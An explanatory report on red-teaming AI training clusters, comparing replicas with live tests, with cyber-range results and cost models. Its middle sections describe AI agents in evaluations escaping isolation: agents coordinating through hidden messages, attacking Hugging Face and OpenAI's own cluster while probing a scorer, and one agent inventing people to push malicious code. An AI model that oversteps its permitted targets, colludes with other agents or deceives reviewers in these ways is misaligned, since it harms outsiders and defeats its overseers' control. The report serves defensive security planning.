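Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the red team got into both networks by sending employees deceptive emails. At the government organisation, it then reached sensitive business systems and cloud services undetected. The organisation's security software raised only low- and medium-severity alerts, and thousands of false alarms obscured them. The red team read the security staff's email and discovered that nobody was responding to the alerts.

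Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describes organisational problems behind this failure. The government organisation had several security teams that used different tools and couldn't see one another's alerts. Analysts looked at some alerts the red team had caused, but they couldn't work out who owned the system involved and dismissed the alerts as a false alarm. They also had no written procedures for escalating a problem.

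At the water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

Insiders who knew about the test then gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had detected the attack. The team gained full control of the system that manages accounts and permissions, and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. The defenders caught it again at a machine that restricted access to the industrial control network. Without the insiders' help, the test would have shown the defenders' speed but not the network's weaknesses. Paganini reports that one of these weaknesses was a password stored in plain text, much like those in the British firms.

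Testing a replica of the government organisation's network could have given a misleadingly good result. The same security software would probably have raised the same alerts, but without thousands of false alarms, a single attentive analyst might have noticed them. The real analysts also had to deal with unfamiliar systems and separate teams, which a copy of the computers would not reproduce. Through the red team's access to the analysts' email, CISA learned that the alerts had arrived and that nobody had acted on them.

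Two volunteers are too few to show how common either result is, and the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. The red team used comparable techniques on both networks, but it emailed the government organisation's staff from a genuine internal address, which may have made that attack harder to spot. Still, the difference between isolating a computer in two minutes and never responding is large, and much of it seems to have come from how the defenders worked.

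### Whether the safeguards suit other industries

A sceptic could object that live tests are tolerable at banks because banks are unusually well prepared. Large banks have duplicate systems, practised recovery plans and decades of experience with supervisors. EU rules partly support this objection. Before requiring a test, the authorities consider how mature a company's recovery plans and monitoring are, and the ECB says it designed TIBER-EU for organisations whose technology is sufficiently mature. An AI developer may have a cluster that is only months old, no second cluster to take over the run, and no regulator with experienced test managers.

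Most of the safeguards concern how people are organised. A company can appoint a control team, forbid certain actions and decide who can stop a test without having duplicate systems. The ECB calls its framework "sector-agnostic" and says that organisations of any type or size can use it. CISA's tests of two organisations that were not banks also relied on trusted insiders and a leg-up, meaning help given to the testers.

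This reply is convincing for tests of theft, because the red team can copy a harmless file and leave everything else alone. It is weaker for tests of sabotage. Stopping a test helps only if someone notices the damage in time. A bank would probably notice within minutes that its payments had stopped, whereas corrupted gradients might not show up in a training run for days. A training run is also harder to restore. A bank can check its accounts against other banks' records of the same payments, but nobody else has a record of what a half-trained model's weights should be.

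Outside supervision is also hard to replace. A developer could hire independent experts to review the plan and watch the test, but they would have no legal power to demand a repair plan afterwards.

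## AI agents in cyber ranges and on real networks

The military exercises and bank tests relied on human red teams, and skilled attackers are scarce. AI agents are much easier to get. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a command line, so it can work through a long task without a person directing each step. By the end of 2026, agents could break into a carefully secured practice network for a few hundred dollars. But in the summer of 2026, agents meant to attack practice systems also attacked real ones.

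### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures new models' hacking ability by having them attack cyber ranges. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of these ranges. One imitates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to attack completely, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. Each range is a chain of weaknesses, so AISI can record how far an agent got as well as whether it finished. The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Agents got further with more computing power, and AISI found no point at which adding more stopped helping.

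In May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives AISI's results for the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Range | What it imitates | Attempts that completed the whole attack |
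|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 that finished; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve it. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

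Some conditions favoured the agents. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The range therefore differed from its design, even though experts had spent five months building it.

The most important omission is the defenders. AISI lists active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts among the features its earlier ranges lacked. An agent on such a range loses nothing by being easy to detect. AISI said in May that it planned to add active defences, but Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching Zero Energy. A 15-hour attack would give a real team plenty of time to notice. At the American water organisation that CISA tested, defenders isolated each infected computer within 20 minutes.

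The Zero Energy result is therefore strong evidence that good settings alone won't keep out a capable agent, but it doesn't show whether alert defenders would catch one.

### AI agents on a university's live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents on the working computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of them open to the public internet. The researchers also gave ten professional testers student-level access and a flat payment of $2,000 each, and asked them to work for at least 10 hours.

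The researchers compared the professionals with six existing AI agents and with ARTEMIS, which they had built themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other a mixture of models. The counts below are calculated from the percentages of valid findings that Lin and colleagues report.

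| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, total | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The professionals often found the same vulnerabilities, so their 69 valid reports covered 49 different ones. Lin and colleagues scored each finding for difficulty and severity, and the better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But agents submitted far more false reports than people, and they struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck early.

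Because the test ran on a live network, the researchers took precautions. University policy protected the testers from legal trouble and banned excessively disruptive or destructive actions. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network for problems. IT staff also helped check and fix the vulnerabilities the testers found. No agent went outside the permitted systems.

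Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of them and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The Cybench results did not predict this gap, probably because the puzzles don't require an agent to keep track of thousands of machines for hours. Each system made only one scored attempt on the live network, so luck may explain part of the difference.

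### Why the two sets of scores can't be compared

The university study used models from 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra is much more capable than any of them. Partly for that reason, these results don't establish that agents always succeed on ranges and do only moderately well on live networks.

The scores also measure different things. An attack on Zero Energy has one goal, which the agent either reaches or doesn't. On the university network, participants looked for as many weaknesses as possible, and nobody knew how many there were, so the share that ARTEMIS found can't be calculated. Most of the 49 vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that many others remained.

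An agent on a range is also free to crash any machine, but the university's testers had to avoid anything destructive. The university network had real users, monthly security scans and equipment accumulated over years. Its IT staff knew about the test and were watching for accidents, so the study, like Zero Energy, provides little evidence about whether defenders would detect an agent.

A fair comparison would run the same agent on a live network and a replica of it, with the same goal, time limit and rules. An AI developer could do this with a small, unimportant part of its own cluster.

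### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated virtual computers, with no internet access.

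OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity took down the package service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

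By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already worked out the hidden codes but expected the scorer to reject any code they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how a code was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

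According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. It found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets on its platform. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

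Agents also attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation didn't cover these later events, so the evidence for them comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

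After the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. It stopped all training of the internal model behind most of the attack and temporarily paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI mentions significant cost and delays but gives no figure.

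A test on practice targets had stopped training for weeks, which is far worse than the 10-minute restarts that follow a crashed server.

### Other ranges with a way out

Two other organisations, including AISI, reported incidents that summer. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs on two ranges in July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

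No agent tried to break into AISI's own systems, so the barrier around them was never tested. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its work about two months later, with real-time monitoring of runs and tighter limits on internet access.

OpenAI (2026) reports that the security company Irregular told models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them some. The company name Irregular had invented for the target also matched a real website, and models attacked that website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

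Agents took unauthorised actions in 8% of AISI's runs. At that rate, there would be about a two in three chance that all five agent runs that produced findings on the university network stayed within the rules. They did, but five runs are too few to rule out a risk of that size. The models and conditions were different, so the 8% isn't an estimate of the risk at the university.

### Testing the range itself

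A range is safe only if its isolation holds, and a developer can't assume it will hold just because the range was designed to be isolated. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated computers before the incident. The range therefore needs its own security test that targets the routes agents could use to escape.

The most important thing to check is what the range shares with the training cluster. At OpenAI, training runs and evaluations used the same research environment and package service, and many of them used the same login for it. If a replica of a training cluster shares an identity system with the original, an agent that takes over the replica's accounts may be able to log in to the real cluster. Shared machines and networks may also let the agent reach the real cluster and cause the damage that the replica was built to prevent.

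Irregular's accident illustrates another problem with faithful replicas. The more closely engineers copy the live cluster, the more of its machine names and addresses they copy too. If they tell an agent to destroy the data on a server called storage-01, and somebody has left a connection open between the replica and the live network, the agent could follow its instructions exactly and destroy the real data. Using different names in the replica would reduce this risk with little effect on most tests.

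The developer could test the isolation by placing the whole range inside a second isolated network that contains only decoys, then asking the red team to get out of the range. An agent that escaped would set off an alarm on a decoy and reach nothing of value. The test should use agents at least as capable as those that will use the range later, because newer models may get past barriers that stopped earlier ones. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

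A range needs to be tested more than once because both the range and the world around it change. Irregular points out that people register new websites all the time, so a made-up name that is safe today may belong to somebody next month. It recommends checking each evaluation again before every run.

The range's staff also have to clean up between runs, as the National Cyber Range does by wiping its machines. On 19 July, agents in one OpenAI evaluation found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Some of AISI's agents also reused accounts that others had left on the internet.

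Monitoring a range is hard because almost everything on it looks like an attack. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of what the models are supposed to do. Watching the boundary is probably easier, since there should be little or no traffic there. The alert that ended AISI's incident flagged data leaving a machine.

Someone must then act on the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI staff understood which evaluation was responsible but let it continue. The banks' control teams have the authority to stop a test, but such authority is of little use if the people on call don't recognise a reason to use it. OpenAI now expects its on-call staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

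Stricter isolation makes a range less realistic. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use it. Internet access matters less on a replica of a training cluster, since the developer mostly wants to know what an intruder could do once inside. The developer can also download the tools an attacker would want to the range in advance. An agent on such a range couldn't look up a newly published flaw during the attack, so the developer would have to keep the tools up to date.

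### What cheap attacks make possible

The incidents justify building ranges more carefully, but not abandoning them. Agents have made attacks on a replica cheap enough for a developer to repeat. At Zero Energy's median cost, one attack a week would cost less than $9,000 a year, about half the earlier estimate for restarting one group of GPUs on a 100,000-GPU cluster.

The saving applies to real weaknesses as well as artificial ones. AISI describes a shared computing system in which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data through a five-step chain. A model found the chain for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

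Repeated attempts are valuable because an agent's results vary. Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a developer that made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of wrongly concluding that the model couldn't do it. The chance that ten independent attempts would all fail is about 3%. Staff can reset a replica after each attempt, but every attack on a live cluster risks breaking it.

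A developer could also check regularly whether attack routes found in the replica exist on the live cluster. Each time an agent finds a route, a program can look up whether the live cluster has the same software versions, permissions and network connections at every step. The developer could use the share of routes that exist on both systems to judge how far to trust the replica, and track that share as the systems diverge. Attacks on the replica would still miss a route that exists only on the live cluster, such as one through a contractor's forgotten account. OpenAI recommends that organisations also use their own red team agents to check the security of production systems continuously.

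The attacks may also be the cheapest part of the work. Engineers have to check every finding, and nearly half of those from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were false. Someone also has to review what the agents did. METR estimates that its investigation of the OpenAI incident used about $400,000 worth of AI models' time, and for much of the analysis it still had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable. More runs also mean more chances for an agent to attack a real system. If that happened in only 1 of every 10,000 simulations, a developer that ran 5,000 a week could expect it about once every two weeks.

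## Dividing a test programme between a replica and a live training cluster

Attacking a replica takes little effort with AI agents, but a developer still has to decide which attacks to try there and which to try on the live cluster. The earlier cases involved the same choice. The ratings in the table are judgements, and "recovery" means recovery from the harm in the preceding column.

| Case | Harm if a test goes wrong | Recovery | Rate of change | Importance of staff behaviour | Where the testers worked |
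|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's network changes | Outage for cloud customers | Minutes to hours | Fast | Low | Emulated copy |
| Netflix's failure experiments | Some customers can't start a video | Seconds to minutes | Fast | Low | Live system, with few users |
| Meta's data-centre drains | Errors and slow service | Minutes to hours | Fast | Medium | Live system |
| Industrial plants | Injury, spoiled goods, lost supply | Hours to months, or never | Slow | High | Mostly spare equipment and passive methods |
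| Aurora generator attack | Wrecked generator | 9 to 18 months or more | Slow | Low | Spare generator on an isolated grid |
| US military commands | Disrupted operations | Largely unknown | Fast | High | Live networks, with simulated damage |
| F-35 | Lost aircraft or dead pilot | Never | Medium | High | Simulator and real flights |
| Large banks | Interrupted payments, leaked data | Hours, if backups work | Fast | High | Live systems, in secret |
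| AI agents' hacking ability | Attacks on outsiders | Weeks | Fast | Low | Isolated ranges |
| Training cluster | Idle chips or a damaged model | Minutes after a crash, weeks or never after corruption | Fast | High for theft | Depends on the test |

### Patterns and exceptions

How quickly people could undo the harm from a test is a better predictor of whether they used a replica or the live system than how severe the harm was. Netflix and Meta could stop a test and restore service, so they tested live. A pilot's death is irreversible and a large generator takes a long time to replace, so people avoided live tests that risked either.

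Banks are the main exception. A failed payment system could affect millions of people, yet regulators insist on live tests, partly to learn how unwarned staff respond. They reduce the risk by forbidding the most destructive actions. Microsoft is also an exception, because it tested a copy even though it could have reversed many bad changes quickly. Its questions were mostly about configuration and an accurate copy cost about $100 an hour, so it had little reason to risk the real network.

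The need for live tests depends more on how long a replica takes to update than on how quickly the live system changes. Microsoft could build a new replica within minutes, while the F-35 simulator fell years behind the aircraft's software.

The AI evaluations show that testing on a replica isn't always less harmful than testing on the live cluster. If the isolation fails, the attack reaches systems whose owners never agreed to a test and haven't prepared for one.

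A training cluster doesn't fit a single row of the table, because it recovers quickly from a crash but may never recover from unnoticed corruption. The developer therefore has to choose between the replica and the live cluster for each test.

### What security standards ask of AI developers

The best-known security benchmarks for AI developers come from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable governments. The tests become more demanding at each level:

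- At SL2, an accredited outside organisation has to carry out a penetration test before the developer considers the system secure.
- At SL3, the developer keeps a protected master copy, or "gold image", of the software that protects the weights, and frequently compares the software in use with it.
- At SL4, red teams attack the buildings and the interfaces through which staff use the weights. People and automated tools also try to copy the weights out.
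- At SL5, the developer actively searches for serious flaws that nobody has reported.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 as of May 2025. If the estimate was right, most had not yet reached the level at which RAND expects attempts to steal the weights, though they may have advanced since.

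Thiergart also leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires tests of whether data can leave the system. It lets each organisation decide how often to run them and doesn't specify whether to use a live system or a replica. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the testing rules in other standards still apply.

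Some live tests would be awkward under the draft's design, which keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that run only code the developer has tested and signed. A red team could ask the developer to sign its tools, but then it would skip one of the main obstacles a real intruder faces. If it found a way to run unsigned code, unapproved software would be running beside the real weights. An enclave with the same hardware and rules but worthless weights would avoid both problems.

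Tools and methods for such tests are still at an early stage. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a MATS page about possible research projects, lists red-teaming frameworks, infrastructure and standards for SL5 among the things to develop.

NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), since finalised (NIST, 2026), says that a test environment for a supercomputer is important but often can't match the production system's scale or specialised hardware. It recommends emphasising different things in different zones, such as logins and permissions in the access zone and performance in the computing zone. This supports building several small replicas, each for one kind of question, rather than a single reduced copy of the whole cluster.

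OpenAI's advice about using red team agents on production systems doesn't show where its own red teams have worked. A developer that reports a successful security test should say whether the red team attacked the live cluster, how long it had, what was off limits and whether the defenders knew about the test. Readers need these details to judge how much weight to give the result.

### How much a clean result is worth

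Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives a rough answer. The figures here are illustrative because nobody has measured them for training clusters.

Imagine 1,000 clusters, of which 300 have a serious weakness. A test on a replica catches 60% of the weaknesses, so it misses 120. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 700 sound clusters, which leaves 665 with a correct clean result. In total, 785 clusters get a clean result, and 120 of them, or 15%, have a serious weakness. The general formula is:

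**chance that a weakness remains = missed weaknesses ÷ all clean results**

A live test that catches 90% of weaknesses misses only 30, so the chance falls to 4%.

| Test | Missed weaknesses | All clean results | Chance that a weakness remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica, catches 60% | 120 | 785 | 15% |
| Replica, attacked repeatedly, catches 75% | 75 | 740 | 10% |
| Live, catches 90% | 30 | 695 | 4% |
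| Live with strict limits, catches 40% | 180 | 845 | 21% |

The second row assumes that a quarter of the weaknesses don't exist on the replica. However many attacks fail, the chance that a weakness remains can't fall below 10% until somebody improves the replica.

The last row shows how restrictions can make a live test less informative than a replica.

The choice of environment matters much less when the red team finds something. Under the same assumptions, a reported weakness is real 84% of the time on the replica and 89% on the live cluster.

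### When a live test is worth the risk

In the example, the live test finds a serious weakness in 270 of the 1,000 clusters and the replica in 180, a difference of 9 percentage points. Suppose that an undiscovered weakness has a 10% chance of leading to a theft that costs $100 million. That loss lies between the reported training costs that RAND quotes for two older models, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. The live test's advantage is then worth:

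**9% × 10% × $100 million = $900,000**

The developer has to compare this with the expected cost of disruption. By the earlier estimates for a 100,000-GPU cluster, a day's outage costs $6.6 million and a discarded week of training costs $46 million. If the live test has a 5% chance of causing a day's outage and a 0.5% chance of ruining a week of training, its expected disruption cost is about $560,000. The live test is therefore worth running if the two tests otherwise cost the same.

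Fairly small changes can reverse the answer. The replica becomes the better choice if any one of these is true and the other figures stay the same:

- A theft would cost less than about $62 million.
- The chance of a serious weakness before the test is below about 19%, perhaps because earlier tests have already found and fixed most of them.
- Both kinds of disruption are ten times as likely, which raises the expected cost to $5.6 million.
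- Restrictions reduce the live test's catch rate below about 79%.

A destructive attack could easily meet the third condition, and the limits needed to make it safe could meet the fourth. A test that copies a harmless file out of the cluster probably meets neither. This difference is the main reason to divide the programme by type of attack, though the exact thresholds depend on invented figures.

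### Tests that belong on a replica

The developer should test firmware exploits on a few spare servers of the same models as the live ones. Guo and Tomlinson point out that malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk. After a firmware attack on a live server, the developer might never be sure that the machine was clean. For the same reason, the spare servers should never join the training cluster.

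The developer can use the same servers to test the chips' own protections. Thiergart and colleagues recommend checking a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The checks cover whether the host computer can read the accelerator's protected memory, whether the chip can prove its identity and state, and whether it rejects unsigned firmware. None of these checks depends on traffic or staff, so doing them during a real training run would add little.

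Destructive sabotage, especially of training data, gradients or checkpoints, also belongs on a replica. Engineers can train a small model twice from the same starting point, tamper with one run, and compare the results. They first need several untouched runs to learn how much the results vary by chance. A live run has no untouched copy to compare against, and the red team's changes could end up in the finished model.

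Some of these attacks work through the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on Rowhammer attacks, which access parts of a chip's memory so intensively that nearby data changes. On a GPU, one can badly reduce a model's accuracy. A red team could try this on a spare GPU that holds a small public model.

A scheduler takeover could stop every job on the live cluster. The red team can instead take over a copy of the scheduler, delete its database and see how long engineers take to restore it. The scheduler is relatively easy to copy because it runs on ordinary processors, as Meta's emulator has shown. The testers only need the current settings and permissions from the live cluster, which a program can read without changing anything.

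The replica shouldn't hold the real weights for any of these tests. RAND warns that thieves can take a less secure copy even if the main one is well protected. A file of random numbers works just as well for testing storage and transfers.

The replica also needs separate accounts. RAND describes an attack on the Sands hotel company in which the intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior engineer's login details and used them to reach the rest of the network.

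### Tests that need the live cluster

The developer should test the detection of unusual data transfers on the live cluster, because the defenders have to distinguish theft from real training traffic. The red team can copy a file of random numbers from the same storage area as the weights and send it to a computer that the developer controls. It should try both slow and fast transfers. The test needs its own speed limit so that it doesn't delay checkpoints.

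Some clusters may cap outgoing data so tightly that a thief would need years to copy the weights. RAND gives the example of a server that releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some thought them highly effective and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues rely on a hardware-enforced cap as the last defence.

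A red team should check what happens when several accounts send data at once. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take a terabyte in 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs only four bits for each number in the model. On that assumption, stealing a one-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per number would take the same intruder five months.

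To test the limit with less data, the red team can use a few test accounts for an hour, measure their combined rate, and check whether an alert links them.

The live cluster is also the place to test credential hygiene, meaning how carefully people store and use passwords and other login details. RAND cites a survey in which 49% of employees kept passwords in plain-text documents, which a replica will usually lack. After a program has searched the real shared folders for passwords, the red team can try a sample of them to see what they give access to, stopping before it changes anything.

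A test of the night shift has to involve the real defenders, with their usual number of alerts and no warning. The red team might start the harmless transfer at 3 a.m. while the control team records when an alert appears, when someone reads it and when someone stops the transfer. The control team also has to step in before an analyst does something drastic, such as disconnecting the checkpoint storage.

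A live test doesn't have to touch every machine. NIST says scanning one of many identical nodes may be enough, and scanning a large shared file system may not be feasible. The developer should first confirm that the nodes are identical, for example with RAND's gold-image comparison. A node that fails the comparison is a better scan target than one that passes.

Tests on either a replica or a live cluster will miss some important leaks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how rivals could steal the methods that developers use to improve their models. It identifies 44 routes, and the experts consulted for it considered recruiting or deceiving people highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. A researcher can give away a valuable idea in conversation without moving any data. That risk needs its own tests, such as checking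 whether staff report a suspicious approach from a stranger.

### Options between a replica and a live run

A developer doesn't always have to choose between a copy and a cluster in the middle of a run. Four arrangements use some of the real equipment at a lower risk:

| Option | What is real | What is missing | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cluster before handover | Hardware, network and building | Old accounts, hasty repairs, normal workload | Destructive tests at full scale |
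| Gap between training runs | Hardware, settings, accounts and staff | Traffic from a real run | Attack routes through shared systems |
| Partition taken out of service | A small part of the hardware and its settings | Full scale, most of the traffic | Tests that need days or weeks |
| Real machines attached to a range | Selected servers, firmware and switches | Most of the cluster and its staff | Firmware attacks that spread across a network |

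Before a new cluster opens, the developer has a rare chance to see how the full system behaves when an attack stops thousands of GPUs at once. The main danger is that an unfinished repair could delay the opening of an expensive cluster. The developer also has to exclude firmware attacks from these tests, for the same reason as on a live server.

Testing the live cluster between training runs lets the red team work with the accounts and settings that have built up over time. NIST similarly suggests checking hardware while a supercomputer is idle. The test costs little if the gap already exists, but extending the gap on a 100,000-GPU cluster costs about $274,000 an hour at the rental price given earlier. Engineers can start a disposable training job to create realistic traffic. The red team must leave no hidden access behind, and engineers should compare the cluster's settings before and after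 the test.

A partition is much cheaper to keep idle. At the same rental price, 32 eight-GPU servers cost about $118,000 a week. The red team can work slowly and repeat its attacks while the main run continues on the other servers. But an attack could reach the main run through a shared network, storage or identity system, so engineers need to separate these or restrict access to them.

Engineers can also do the opposite and attach real machines to a range's emulated network. For example, the red team could compromise a real server's management controller and then try to reach hundreds of emulated ones. This would show whether the network's settings stop the attack from spreading. It wouldn't show whether the exploit works on other models of controller, so engineers should attach at least one server with each model.

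### Calibrating the replica against the live cluster

The developer needs to find out how well the replica predicts results on the live cluster. The simplest method is to take a random sample of the weaknesses found on the replica and retry them live, leaving out the destructive steps. The sample should include several types of weakness, because a replica can match the live cluster's permissions without matching its alerts.

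Suppose 16 of 20 weaknesses sampled from the replica's findings also work on the live cluster. The best estimate is that 80% of all the findings would work there, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Engineers should look into the four that failed, because each failure means that the replica differs from the live cluster or that the live defences stopped the attack.

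Retrying the replica's findings can't reveal the weaknesses that the replica lacks. For that, the developer needs a separate live test by a red team that hasn't seen the replica's results. Suppose the replica test finds 24 weaknesses that engineers confirm on the live cluster, the live test finds 36, and 22 appear on both lists:

- The replica test found 22 of the live test's 36, so its catch rate is about 61%.
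- The live test found 22 of the replica's 24, so its catch rate is about 92%.
- The estimated total is 24 × 36 ÷ 22, or about 39. The two lists contain 38 different weaknesses, which suggests that about one is still undiscovered.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that a weakness found in one test is no more likely to be found in the other. Both teams will probably find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones, so the true total is likely to be higher than estimated and both catch rates lower. The estimates would still be better than the invented 60% and 90%.

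The developer can use automatic drift detection to decide when to repeat a test. When a setting or software version that a result depends on changes, a program can update the replica and rerun only the affected tests. A typical attack on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so the developer could afford to have an agent rerun a test after most changes that matter. Live tests will be less frequent, but the developer should run a new one when the alert rules or the night-shift team change.

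### The case for using only replicas

A training cluster may be much easier to copy than a bank. It has thousands of nearly identical servers, and software can generate most of their settings from one source. If the cluster met the draft SL5 standard, the systems around the weights would be even simpler, because its enclaves would run only a short list of signed programs. The replica could then contain almost everything that matters to an intruder who is already inside the cluster.

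After a live test, the developer may also be unable to rule out the red team as the cause of any strange behaviour in the finished model. This risk is more serious with AI agents, since some have attacked systems outside their permitted targets. An agent on a replica can make thousands of attempts, while a cautious developer might allow only a few on the live cluster.

These are good reasons to keep sabotage tests and most AI agents on replicas, but much weaker reasons to give up all live tests. A team that copies a file of random numbers and has no permission to write to the training storage is very unlikely to damage the model. Even if the servers are very uniform, the developer still needs to know whether tired analysts respond to an alert and whether somebody has left a password in a shared folder.

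### The case for compulsory live tests

A developer that chooses its own tests has an incentive to choose one it is likely to pass. It can attack a replica that is tidier than the live cluster, find nothing and announce that the cluster passed. The people who built the replica may believe it is accurate because they don't know about the accounts and connections they left out. Compulsory live tests would remove the option of testing only a replica, as they have for large European banks.

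The developer also pays for any disruption but bears only part of the harm if somebody steals a dangerous model. Thiergart notes that thieves could remove the safety training from stolen weights, and the developer would no longer control who used them. The earlier calculation assumed that a theft cost $100 million. If the harm to everyone else brought the total to $1 billion, the live test's advantage would rise from $900,000 to $9 million. A live test could then be worthwhile for society even when the developer would lose money on it.

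This argument justifies compulsory live tests of theft, detection and response, but not compulsory sabotage of a real training run. A damaged model could harm the public too, and even the bank rules forbid testers from deliberately interrupting critical services. A sensible rule would require a harmless attempt at theft on the live cluster and let developers test sabotage on a replica if they show outside experts how the replica compares with the live cluster.
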